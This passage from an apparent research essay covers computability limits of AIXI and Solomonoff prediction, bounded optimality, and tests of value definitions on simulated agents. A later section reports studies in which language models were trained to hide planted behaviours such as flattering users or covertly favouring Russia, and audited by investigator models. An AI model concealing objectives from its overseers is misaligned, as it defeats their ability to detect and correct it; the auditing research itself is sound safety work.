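| Has it stopped by step 1,000? | a direct check | Δ1 |
| Does it ever stop? | there is a step | Σ1 |
| Does it run for ever? | for every step | Π1 |
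| Does it print infinitely many digits? | for every number, there is a step | Π2 |
| Does it print only finitely many? | there is a step such that, for every later step | Σ2 |

Δ1 contains the computable questions. A question belongs to Δ2 if it has both a Σ2 form and a Π2 form, and these are exactly the limit computable questions. The halting problem is one of them, but the question about infinitely many digits is not. The levels also correspond to imaginary machines. A computer with an oracle for the halting problem could settle every question in Δ2, one with an oracle for whether those computers halt could settle every question in Δ3, and so on.

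This also gives a place to the definitions of values. With a halting oracle, we could find the Kolmogorov complexity of a string by checking which short programs stop and then running them. So if complexity is the only uncomputable step in Ku's program, as Ku believed, the program is limit computable. Christiano's definition is too, even if the simulated person can ask whether ordinary programs halt, as long as she always finishes. (This applies to the rule that turns brain data into a goal. A single number like U is trivially computable, since some program just prints it.)

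### Why AIXI fails and a close relative passes

Leike and Hutter found two obstacles when they applied the test to AIXI. The first is that two actions can be equally good. Suppose an agent keeps improving its estimates of the value of two actions. If the true values are 0.7 and 0.6, its choice eventually settles. If both are exactly 0.7, its estimate for the first action may be higher by 0.001 today and its estimate for the second higher by 0.0001 tomorrow, and the agent may keep switching between them forever. Either action would be optimal, but the agent can't easily discover that they are tied.

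The agent can avoid this by accepting a small loss, for example by keeping its current choice until another option's estimated value is higher by more than 0.01. Once the estimates have almost stopped changing, every switch brings a real gain, so the agent can switch only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter show that the margin can even shrink towards zero over time.

The second obstacle is that the original AIXI formula for an agent without a fixed lifetime counts rewards only in futures that never end, even though AIXI's hypotheses include programs that stop producing percepts. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The formula assigns the first action a value of 0, so AIXI chooses the second.

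Asking whether a future never ends has the same form as asking whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Leike and Hutter's replacement formula counts every reward that arrives before the end. Since they assume that no reward is negative, discovering another reward can't lower the total, and the agent doesn't have to check whether the future ends. The table shows the lowest level at which they could place each version.

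| Version of AIXI | Exactly optimal | Within a fixed margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| No fixed lifetime, counts only endless futures | Δ4 | Δ3 |
| No fixed lifetime, counts every reward | Δ3 | Δ2 |

They also prove for the middle row that even an almost optimal agent is not limit computable on some universal machines. Their bounds for the other two rows do not settle whether an exactly optimal AIXI can pass.

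Accepting any option within a small margin of the best works for AIXI but not for a definition of values. AIXI's score measures what the agent wants, so an action within 0.01 of the best is nearly as good as the best, and ties can be broken arbitrarily. In Ku's program, the score measures how well a decision algorithm explains a brain. An interpretation on which a man wants cake and one on which he wants to be thin may score almost the same but lead to opposite recommendations, so a definition of values has to select the correct one.

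### Convergence without a signal

A limit computable version of AIXI has an anytime algorithm, which gives some answer whenever we stop it. Wyeth and Hutter note that the version built on reflective oracles has one too, although it relies partly on chance. A program can calculate π to any precision we choose in advance, but according to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), it can calculate a limit computable number only to "arbitrary but unknown precision".

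*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that no single procedure can find, for every converging series of yes-or-no guesses, a stage after which the guess never changes. If one could, we could solve the halting problem by applying it to the guesses about whether a program stops, then running the program up to that stage. Somebody might still find such a stage for one particular approximation, just as a bound might exist for a logical inductor's beliefs about one particular definition.

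The guesses need not improve steadily either. Suppose a search has found programs that give a string an estimated Solomonoff prior of 0.04, and half of this weight comes from programs that go on to print a 1. The predicted probability of a 1 is then ½. The search next finds new programs that print the string but have not yet printed the next symbol, which raises the estimate to 0.08 and lowers the prediction to ¼. When these programs print a 1, the prediction jumps to ¾. The prediction can move either way because it is a ratio of two estimates, even though each estimate only rises towards its true value.

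A change that seems to improve an ideal can also mean that no algorithm converges to it. Leike and Hutter show that Solomonoff's prior remains limit computable after normalization, the usual correction for programs that stop printing. Removing those programs instead seems more principled, but on some universal machines the result is not limit computable.

Their condition makes sense for an ideal that somebody wants to approximate, but calling an ideal that fails it "useless" is too strong. AIXI's original formula failed the test, and they found a better one by working out why the original ranked 0.01 above 1, without having to approximate anything.

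### A working approximation

The best-known attempt to build something like AIXI is an agent called MC-AIXI-CTW. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) treats AIXI as an "optimality notion", a standard of ideal behaviour, and replaces both of its main parts with methods that are practical to compute.

To plan, AIXI examines every possible future. Their agent instead samples hundreds or thousands of futures, spending more samples on actions that have done well so far. To learn, AIXI averages over all programs, while their agent averages over simple tree-shaped models and gives smaller trees more weight. Each tree predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, between 32 and 96 in the experiments. Context tree weighting calculates the average exactly without listing all the trees.

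The agent learned eight small games and mazes from experience, including noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random and a form of poker with three cards. It did at least as well as two other learning programs and came close to the best possible score, though the poker took five million cycles of experience. In a version of Pacman with about 10^60 states, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

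The agent follows AIXI's outline. It takes a weighted average over models, favors simple ones, and searches through the futures they predict. One of AIXI's theorems also applies to it. If the true environment is among the models and has weight w, the agent's expected squared prediction errors sum to at most −ln w, however long it runs. For a weight of 1/1,000, that bound is about 7.

But this guarantee holds only if the true model is among those considered, which is why AIXI considers so many. No tree of limited depth can predict the digits of π, for example, and Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. The agent also lacked AIXI's built-in exploration, which depends on planning for an entire lifetime. It looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead, so its designers made it act at random at least 90 percent of the time at first, and less often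 as it learned.

Even the planning mattered less than one might expect. When Veness and colleagues replaced the search with a cruder one that compared only the next actions, the average reward barely changed in six of the eight tests. The large exception was a game in which the agent has to listen for a tiger, stand up and then open a door, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

AIXI has influenced later systems less than this experiment might suggest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that AIXI's theory has not been the main force behind modern AI, even though Hutter, who created AIXI, is a co-author. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, from which engineers can't immediately work out how to build a modern engine. The paper also argues that training a large model to predict internet text can be viewed as approximating universal compression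 with limited resources. If this is right, AIXI helps explain why the method works so well, but this is not evidence that AIXI led anyone to it.

### Two defences that conflict

An approximation may lack the properties that made the ideal attractive. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) discusses two standard defences of Solomonoff's prior. Some critics object that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and its defenders answer that all versions almost surely converge on the same predictions as data accumulate. Others object that nobody can compute the prior, and its defenders answer that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that the defenders can't give both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

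The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any program that gives a probability for the next bit, we can define a sequence in which each bit is the one the program gives the lower probability, based on the bits so far, or 0 if the two probabilities are equal. The program never gives the actual next bit a probability above ½, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Yet a computer can generate this sequence by running the program and reversing its forecasts. Therefore no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's prior, which gives every computable sequence a positive probability.

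For a program that always gives a probability of ½, the construction produces an endless run of zeros, and the program still gives ½ after a million of them. Another program might predict the zeros perfectly, but it will have a different blind spot. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that applies to such differences. If one predictor allows something that another rules out, the first must give some probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

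Letting the program run longer each day doesn't help, because a program that runs for n hours on day n is still a program. We could restrict ourselves to approximations that have the same blind spots, but then we would be assuming that certain computable patterns never occur, which Solomonoff's prior was supposed to avoid.

Tom Sterkenburg analysed whether Solomonoff's method escapes Putnam's argument and, according to Neth, concluded that "Putnam's argument stands". Putnam had asked for a computable predictor that can learn every computable pattern, but Solomonoff's can learn them all only because it is not computable. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, adds that computable predictors must be complex to learn complex sequences, and that mathematicians can no longer prove how powerful a predictor is once it exceeds a moderate complexity.

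Neth grants that the problem would be solved if a reasoner really held the uncomputable prior and used approximations only to report it, as a calculator reports π, but finds it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior. The same doubt applies to an AI whose goal is QACI. The AI may store the formula, but its actions depend on the beliefs it manages to calculate. Two AIs with the same formula and different approximations might never come to agree on what the formula recommends.

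But Neth shows only that agreement is not guaranteed. Putnam constructs his sequences by reversing a predictor's own forecasts. The weather doesn't respond to forecasts this way, though a hostile agent that could run a copy of the AI might.

### When nearer is worse

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a more general warning in 1956, known as the theory of the second best. When one condition for an ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

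Suppose a factory makes paint. The qth ton is worth 10 − q to its buyer, costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of damage to a river. The net benefit of q tons is 4q − q²/2, which reaches its maximum of 8 at 4 tons. The factory would make 4 tons if it paid for the damage and competition pushed the price down to its costs.

| | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Factory doesn't pay for the damage | 4 tons, benefit 8 | 8 tons, benefit 0 |
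| Factory pays for the damage | 2 tons, benefit 6 | 4 tons, benefit 8 |

A monopolist produces less to keep the price high. If the factory is a monopoly and doesn't pay for the damage it causes, the two faults happen to cancel out. Introducing competition then satisfies one more of the ideal conditions but destroys the entire benefit.

Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, warns against reading too much into the theorem, which concerns quantities that trade off against each other and interact in producing value. If we can't achieve the ideal ratio between two of these quantities, we should not aim for the ideal ratio between any of them. But if each good contributes to the total separately, and more of it is always better, Schwarz suggests that the best achievable state is plausibly the one closest to the ideal. The second condition is needed because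 otherwise, if the ideal amount of something is 7 but we can only have less than 6, the best available amount might be 2.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2020) extends the theorem of the second best from economics to moral and political principles. In *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a critic of the theorem's use in economics considers it suitable for "blackboard demonstrations" but not for public issues. That objection doesn't rule out using it here, because ideal agents exist only in theory.

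An ideal agent has the right goal and is good at pursuing it, but bringing an AI closer to the ideal in only one of these respects can make outcomes worse. If an AI has the wrong goal but is too weak to do much about it, making it plan more like AIXI can increase the harm it does by making it better at pursuing that goal.

### Becoming less incoherent

Philosophers have found that some steps towards obeying the laws of probability are sure to help. Suppose that Ann is 60 percent confident that it will rain and also 60 percent confident that it will not. She therefore considers 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The error in the table is the sum of the squared distances between her two credences and the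 truth, which is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't.

| Credence in rain, in no rain | Sure loss | Error if it rains | Error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60 | 20 cents | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.55, 0.55 | 10 cents | 0.505 | 0.505 |
| 0.95, 0.10 | 5 cents | 0.01 | 1.71 |

By moving to the second row, Ann reduces her sure loss and becomes more accurate whatever the weather. Julia Staffel, partly in work with Glauber De Bona, defends approximate coherence on these grounds. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes her result as showing that, for any incoherent credences, at least one nudge towards coherence is guaranteed to bring both benefits. Not every nudge does, since the third row is the most coherent of the three by the bookmaker's measure but is far less accurate if the day stays dry.

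Konek admires the result but thinks it needs a small repair to show that coherence makes credences better guides to action. We want more from credences than avoiding sure losses. Someone in a desert who is 99 percent sure of rain and 1 percent sure of no rain is coherent, but carries an umbrella every day even though it rarely rains.

Learning can also undo progress toward coherence. *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) argues that updating by Bayes's rule can make an incoherent person more or less coherent, depending on what she observes. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.5 that a patient has flu and 0.6 that he doesn't, for a total of 1.1, when coherence requires a total of 1. A test is right 80 percent of the time, and she considers both results equally likely. A positive result changes her credences to 0.8 and 0.24, and the total falls to 1.04. A negative result changes them to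 0.2 and 0.96, and the total rises to 1.16.

### Choosing programs instead of actions

A designer could also start from the machine she has. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that a chess program may be sure to find the perfect move but take 10^50 times too long. In their notation, a perfectly rational agent follows the function

f_opt = argmax_f V(f, E),

where f can be any function from what the agent has perceived to what it does, E is a set of environments with probabilities, and V is the average utility that results. They propose to look for the best program instead:

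l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E),

where M is a particular machine and L_M is the set of programs it can run. They call an agent with such a program bounded optimal. Slow thinking now counts against a program, because a chess player who is still thinking when the clock runs out loses. And since the machine can run only finitely many programs, one of them must be at least as good as all the others.

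In one of their examples, an agent has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give advice worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment within ten seconds, and the agent must then act on the best advice it has. The 7-second rule has a 0.3 probability of finishing in time, so running it alone has an expected value of 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. Running the 5-second rule alone has an expected value of 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three rules does better, so a designer who chose the rule with the best advice would build a worse agent.

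Bounded optimality still needs an ideal, because V measures results with a utility function, which Russell and Subramanian treat as part of the problem the designer has to solve. In their main illustration, a machine that sorts mail, the designer can count the letters that end up in the wrong bin. If the utility function is Christiano's, nobody can calculate V for even one program. Finding the best program can also be hopeless. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, and Russell and Subramanian did not claim to know which of them plays chess best.

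### Advice from a better self

Moral philosophers have also distinguished between imitating an ideal and using it to judge the options an actual person has. In 1986 Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed and clear-thinking version of him would want *him* to want in his actual circumstances. For example, an unwell traveller longs for milk without knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. His informed self would want him to want water.

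Michael Smith later used the example of a squash player to explain why a person's actual circumstances matter. The player has lost badly and is so angry that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If he were fully rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over while this angry, he will lose control and hit his opponent. Smith concludes that the player should follow his rational self's advice, which is to leave the court, rather than his rational self's example.

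The advice is good only to the extent that the adviser cares about the person receiving it. David Sobel objected that an adviser with vastly richer experience might see our lives as we would see life after severe brain damage, and might even prefer that our lives end. Connie Rosati questioned whether someone who had absorbed full information about every life she could lead would still be enough like her original self for her wishes to have authority.

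Christiano's simulated person gives a verdict on our world, so she can act as an adviser if she is unselfish enough. Ku's program instead gives the AI the utility function that people would reach by reflecting. Suppose that Mara, after reflection, would want to spend her evenings at the opera, while the actual Mara loves jazz and would be miserable there. If the wish is only about the reflective Mara's own evenings, it gives no reason to send the actual Mara to the opera. The reflective Mara might also want her unreflective self to have jazz, but Ku's outline has no separate step for eliciting this kind of advice.

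### What an ideal can still do

An ideal that nobody can compute is most useful as a measure when someone can work out the best result by other means. In the three-card poker game, for example, the second player can average at most 1/18 (about 0.056) of a chip per round against a perfect opponent. The agent that Veness and colleagues built averaged 0.06 to two decimal places, so we know it played about as well as possible. For definitions of values, it is hard to find cases where anyone knows the right answer.

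A limited reasoner can rely on an ideal as a direction to move in only if someone has shown that the particular step toward it helps. Staffel has shown this for certain changes in credences. Nobody has shown it for Ku's program. A longer search for short descriptions might replace a roughly correct reading of someone's brain with a wrong one, and find the right one only much later.

An ideal can also supply constraints without being approximated. If an agent with unlimited computing power would seize its reward signal, a faster computer won't remove the same motive from a limited agent, though a slower one may keep the motive from showing. The first version of Ku's program didn't rank gambles even with unlimited computing power, so a limited computer could not have recovered a ranking from it either. But a design that succeeds with unlimited computing power may still fail with limited power,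 as the eventually-Friendly AI shows.

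## Testing value definitions on simulated agents whose values are known

Nobody has a verified description of human values to test a definition against, but someone who builds a simulated agent knows its utility function because she chose it. Neither Ku's program nor Kosoy's PreDCA will ever run on a brain, though either could in principle run on a system with sixteen possible behaviours. The builder could then check whether the definition returns the utility function she gave the agent.

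One person chooses a utility function and writes an agent that pursues it, well or badly. She then gives a second person only what the definition takes as input, after removing labels such as `wants_warmth` that would give the answer away. He applies the definition and writes down the result before he sees her choice. They then check whether both functions recommend the same actions, including in situations the agent has never faced. They ignore differences in zero point and scale, since a function that assigns two outcomes the values 0 and 1 expresses the same preferences as one that assigns them 3 and 13.

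Uncomputability is a small obstacle at this scale. Every program in a small language without loops stops, so a computer can find the shortest description by trying programs in order of length. The pair would then be testing a close variant of the definition, but they can repeat the test in a second small language to see whether the substitution affects the result.

This test compares the whole definition with a fact about the agent, whereas Ku's automated tests compare single procedures with expected outputs. Testing Ku's definition requires a more elaborate agent than testing PreDCA does, because Ku's definition returns what someone would value after better reasoning. The builder might give the agent a craving for cigarettes and one higher-order rule to drop any wish that shortens its life. The definition would fail the test if it returned the craving.

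### A robot with sixteen policies

PreDCA scores a utility function by subtracting the function's complexity from g, which measures in bits how rare it is for a random policy to serve that function at least as well as the agent does.

A robot is in one of four corridors with equal probability and turns left or right. A heater is on the left in corridors 1 and 4 and on the right in corridors 2 and 3. A policy fixes one turn for each corridor, so there are 2⁴ = 16 policies, which we treat as equally likely. The builder has chosen warmth as the utility function, and her robot turns left, right, right, left in corridors 1 to 4.

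The tester considers three utility functions. One counts the corridors in which the robot reaches the heater, and another counts right turns. The third, "do exactly what you do", is 1 if the robot makes exactly the turns it does make and 0 otherwise. Suppose they take 2, 1 and 5 bits to specify, with the third longest because it lists four turns. The table also covers a second robot, which also seeks warmth but wrongly turns right in corridor 4.

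| Utility function | Cost | No mistakes: policies at least as good | Score | One mistake: policies at least as good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 2 | 1 of 16 | 2.0 | 5 of 16 | −0.3 |
| Right turns | 1 | 11 of 16 | −0.5 | 5 of 16 | 0.7 |
| Exactly what it does | 5 | 1 of 16 | −1.0 | 1 of 16 | −1.0 |

For the robot that makes no mistakes, only its own policy finds all four heaters, so g for warmth is log₂ 16 = 4, and the score is 4 − 2 = 2. "Do exactly what you do" also has a g of 4, but it has a larger penalty, so its score is lower. Converting the scores into probabilities gives warmth 77 percent, and the definition passes the test.

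The second robot reaches three heaters and makes three right turns. Five policies in 16 do at least as well on either count, so the simpler utility function wins, and the definition now gives right turns 55 percent and warmth 28 percent. This is a wrong but low-confidence answer based on four observations. With 40 corridors, heaters equally often on each side, and ten mistakes split evenly between left and right, only about one policy in 900 would reach at least as many heaters. Warmth would then score 7.8 and right turns −0.2. But if all ten mistakes were right turns, the two would still have the same g, and right turns would still win by one bit.

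More data makes the results worse for an agent that is systematically mistaken, like the doctor who bled his patients. Suppose the builder gives a warmth-seeking robot a map with every heater on the wrong side. The robot turns right, left, left, right and never gets warm. Every policy finds at least as much warmth as the robot's, so warmth scores −2. If we add "cold" to the list with a penalty of 3 bits, it scores 1, more than anything else. In 40 corridors it would score 37, so the definition would assign nearly all the probability to the robot wanting cold, when it wants warmth. A defender of PreDCA could reply that the measure is only for agents whose beliefs are mostly true. That assumption may hold well enough for people's beliefs about where the heater is, but much less well for their beliefs about medicine or the afterlife.

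### From devices to causal experiments

No one appears to have run this test on a full definition of values. The closest experiments began with the simpler question of whether a system has goals at all. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A program then assessed from the path alone whether the triangle was an agent heading for a balloon or a device reacting to whatever was in front of it. A device was a table that gave a move for each of 24 combinations of the last move and what was ahead. An agent took the best step towards its balloon, except for some fraction of wrong steps. The program started with equal probabilities for agent and device.

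| Path | Verdict | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | agent | 900 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| In circles for 25 steps | device | over 100 million to 1 |
| 100 random steps | device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy path gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and the balloon was hard to reach. The last row is less reassuring than it looks because the program had to choose between "agent" and "device". A model that gave each of the four moves a probability of ¼ would have predicted the random path about 20 times better than the devices did.

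Another path headed for one balloon, then turned and went to a different one. When the program assumed that agents never change their goals, it rated the path as overwhelmingly likely to be a device's. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional goal changes, it rated the path as overwhelmingly likely to be an agent's. A definition of values that assumes fixed preferences might similarly misread someone who changes her mind.

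Orseau and colleagues also described an ideal version that uses Solomonoff's prior and in effect inverts AIXI, inferring its reward from its actions. Its weakness is that some short program can compute what an agent with a given goal would do, and that program is itself a device. Describing something as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of bits beyond describing it as an agent, however purposeful it looks. They suggested a prior that also penalizes running time, which weakens this effect.

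Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that such methods consider only what a system actually does. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse can go left or right over ice, which sends it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it changes direction. It also adapts to changes in the ice, but only if its position affects whether it gets cheese. The method infers from this that the mouse values the cheese for its own sake and its position only as a means.

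Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the right decisions and utilities under five assumptions, one of which is that every agent maximizes expected utility in every situation. They worked their examples on paper. In a chain of three variables without any agent, the algorithm correctly finds none. When a human and a robot assistant share a utility function, it wrongly merges them into a single agent. This would be a problem for a protocol like PreDCA, which has to distinguish the user from everything that helps her. The algorithm also misses an agent whose choice affects its utility only by changing how another agent decides.

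*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) later replaced the yes-or-no answer with a number. It measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function with some degree of competence. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, because the best such prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

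Their second experiment is almost a test with known values. The agent moves on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. They computed the best policies for goals of one to four squares and scored each policy against its true reward. They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy.

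| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With four goal squares, the policy still heads for the nearest ones. A utility function that rewards only those squares scores nearly twice as high as the true reward, because it is harder to satisfy and satisfying it therefore counts as better evidence of purpose. This result is reasonable for measuring how goal-directed a policy is, which was what MacDermott and colleagues wanted to do, but a definition of values that picked the highest score would get the agent's goal wrong. To tell the two goals apart, a tester could block the nearest squares and see whether the agent plans a route to the others. The first row shows a separate problem: the search found a utility function that scored lower than the true reward. The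 algorithm guarantees only a lower bound, so a wrong answer may come from the search rather than the measure.

### Agents with known biases

These experiments treat an agent's mistakes mostly as noise, but people's mistakes are more regular than that. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built two regular kinds of mistake into simulated agents. One was false belief, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. The other was hyperbolic discounting, which makes someone prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but take the $100 when day 30 arrives.

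Evans and colleagues simulated agents who walk through a small town to find lunch. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. Beth, who has the same tastes, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. In one test, an agent ate doughnuts on two trips and went to the café on one. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that it preferred the café, and 54 percent of 50 people who saw the same trips agreed. With a margin of seven points either way, that may not have been a majority of people in general. More importantly, these people did not know the agent's true preference, so the experiment shows only that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's. Evans and colleagues listed finding a better standard than human judgement among their priorities.

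Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, had such a standard because they simulated agents with known rewards. Some of the agents gave in to temptation, some misjudged risks, and some looked only a few steps ahead. The researchers trained a neural network on tasks with known rewards to learn how an agent plans, then used it to infer the reward in new tasks. This worked better than assuming the wrong bias. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network reduced accuracy by far more than learning the bias increased it. If someone tested a definition of values through a large approximation and the test failed, it would be hard to tell whether the definition or the approximation was at fault. This is a good reason to start with cases as small as the sixteen policies.

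We cannot work out what an agent wants from its behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), and Shah and colleagues give a short version of the argument. An agent's behaviour results from a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns rewards into actions. For every reward function there is a planner that ignores it and does exactly what the agent did, so every reward function fits the data. Requiring the agent to plan in the same way on every task does not help, because an agent that maximizes a reward behaves just like one that minimizes the reward's negative. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because a planner that ignores its reward takes hardly more words to describe than the behaviour itself.

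A builder may not know what an agent values even if she wrote its code. Suppose she writes one robot that maximizes warmth and another that minimizes the negative of warmth. The two would act the same way. PreDCA's measure depends only on the policy, so it must give the same result for both. Ku's program also depends on the robots' internal causal structure, so its results might differ. But it isn't clear that the robots have different values, and McDermott's warning about names applies to the variable that the builder has called `utility`. Her claim that two agents have different values is better supported if she can say how they would act differently after some change in their circumstances.

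A tester should not give the agent only easy choices, because some situations reveal much more about its values than others. *Human irrationality* (2021), for example, describes an agent near a hole and two rewards of different sizes. A rational agent walks away from the hole however much it values the rewards, so its choice doesn't reveal how much it values them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward it likes more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions in which the decider trades one kind of error against another. The less certain the situations are, the easier it is to identify the trade-off, and it can be identified even for people who decide imperfectly.

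### Language models with planted behaviours

More recent tests use language models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained one to pursue an objective and conceal it, and three of four human teams found the objective. Human teams can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used another language model as the investigator in *AuditBench* and had it examine each of 56 models 16 times with each set of tools.

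Each of the 56 models has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues used 50 scenarios per model to check that the behaviour was present, and trained the models not to confess to it. The investigator questions a model, submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any is right. With ordinary chat it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used another model to write varied openings, which the questioned model continued as plain text rather than as an assistant.

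The average combines very different results, depending on how the target models were trained. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from example conversations and then gone through the stricter of two kinds of secrecy training. A tool that prompts a model to continue documents unsurprisingly works best on models trained on documents, but a researcher who had built only such models would have thought the problem nearly solved.

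These tests didn't involve a definition of values, and flattering every user isn't a utility function. The tests are also probably too easy in one respect, because narrow training leaves traces that may be simpler to find than values that emerged gradually. But they show how researchers can know the correct answer for a system that nobody designed line by line. They can train a specific trait into the system and confirm by separate means that it took hold.

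### What a pass is worth

If a definition gives a confident wrong answer for a simple agent within its stated scope, it is false as it stands. Its author can narrow the scope, for instance to adult human brains, but should do so before the test and say which feature of brains the definition requires.

Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. The natural way to build an agent with known values is to write down a utility function and attach a planner, so a definition based on identifying those two parts will naturally succeed. Brains didn't come about that way, and the definition may fail on them. The proof by Kenton and colleagues has the same limitation, because it assumes agents that maximize expected utility. Even within one kind of agent, a few successes prove little, since a definition that is wrong about one agent in twenty has a 36 percent chance of getting through twenty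 of them without an error.

The most useful control would be agents built in an unfamiliar way. Someone who has not read the definition could build them, perhaps as a committee of simple rules that vote, or as a network that evolved by selection. But the less of an agent a builder designs by hand, the less sure she can be of its values. For example, a network trained to reach any of four squares may have learned to prefer the nearest. She then has to check the agent's values separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did with their scenarios.

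*Systems with no values* test whether a definition finds purposes everywhere. Suppose the builder of the corridor robot tosses a coin for each turn. One of the three utility functions then scores above zero for 6 of the 16 possible results, so a tester who took any positive score as a sign of purpose would be wrong more than a third of the time. A higher threshold reduces this error. If the costs are the lengths of code words, none of which is the beginning of another, the chance that a random policy scores t or more on any utility function is at most 2^(−t). With a threshold of 10, the tester would be wrong less than once in a thousand tries, but with four corridors no robot can score that much for warmth. This guarantee doesn't cover regular but purposeless systems, like the triangle running in circles, so the tester needs to include some of those as well.

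Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give further examples in their criticism of MacDermott and colleagues' measure. A mouse looks for cheese where there is none, a stone craves cheese but cannot move, and a mouse "collects" a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. In each case, no behaviour does better than acting at random. The measure is zero for a goal that the system cannot affect, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this doesn't distinguish a mouse that wants the missing cheese from one that does not care. The builder of the simulation could have programmed either mouse. A good definition should use something besides behaviour to tell them apart, or else report that it can't.

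Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The builder of a simulated mouse knows which, because she chose its goal, and she can swap the cheese for bread to test whether the definition predicts what the mouse does next. The problem remains for real mice and people.

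*Re-encodings that should change nothing* check whether an answer depends on how the agent is described. Swapping "left" and "right" throughout the corridor example is one. For another, suppose that corridor 4 has red walls on half the days and blue walls on the others, and that the robot can see the colour but ignores it. There are now 32 policies, and the robot without mistakes scores 3 for warmth instead of 2. A builder could raise the score as far as she liked by adding more wall colours, even if ignoring an irrelevant colour is arguably real evidence of purpose. The definition could prevent this by giving more weight to simple policies, most of which also ignore the colour.

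Two published methods have trouble with the mouse example. MacDermott and colleagues object that the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent if the modeller labels certain variables as "mechanisms", but not if she describes the same situation without those labels. Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, even a negative one, doesn't change the result of their own measure, so a mouse that always runs from the cheese gets the same score as one that always runs to it. They mention that adding a plus or minus sign would fix this, but leave it out for simplicity. A definition of values needs that sign to distinguish seeking something from avoiding it.

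*Agents with known biases* should range from those that make rare mistakes to those that make the same mistake every time, because the corridor robots show that a definition can work for the first kind and fail for the second. They should also include agents that have false beliefs about the world, give in to temptation, or change their minds. If the definition reports probabilities, the tester can check whether answers given a 70 percent probability are right about 70 percent of the time. For the robot with the reversed map, PreDCA's measure would assign nearly all the probability to a wrong answer every time.

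## What verified software and proofs show about errors in the specification

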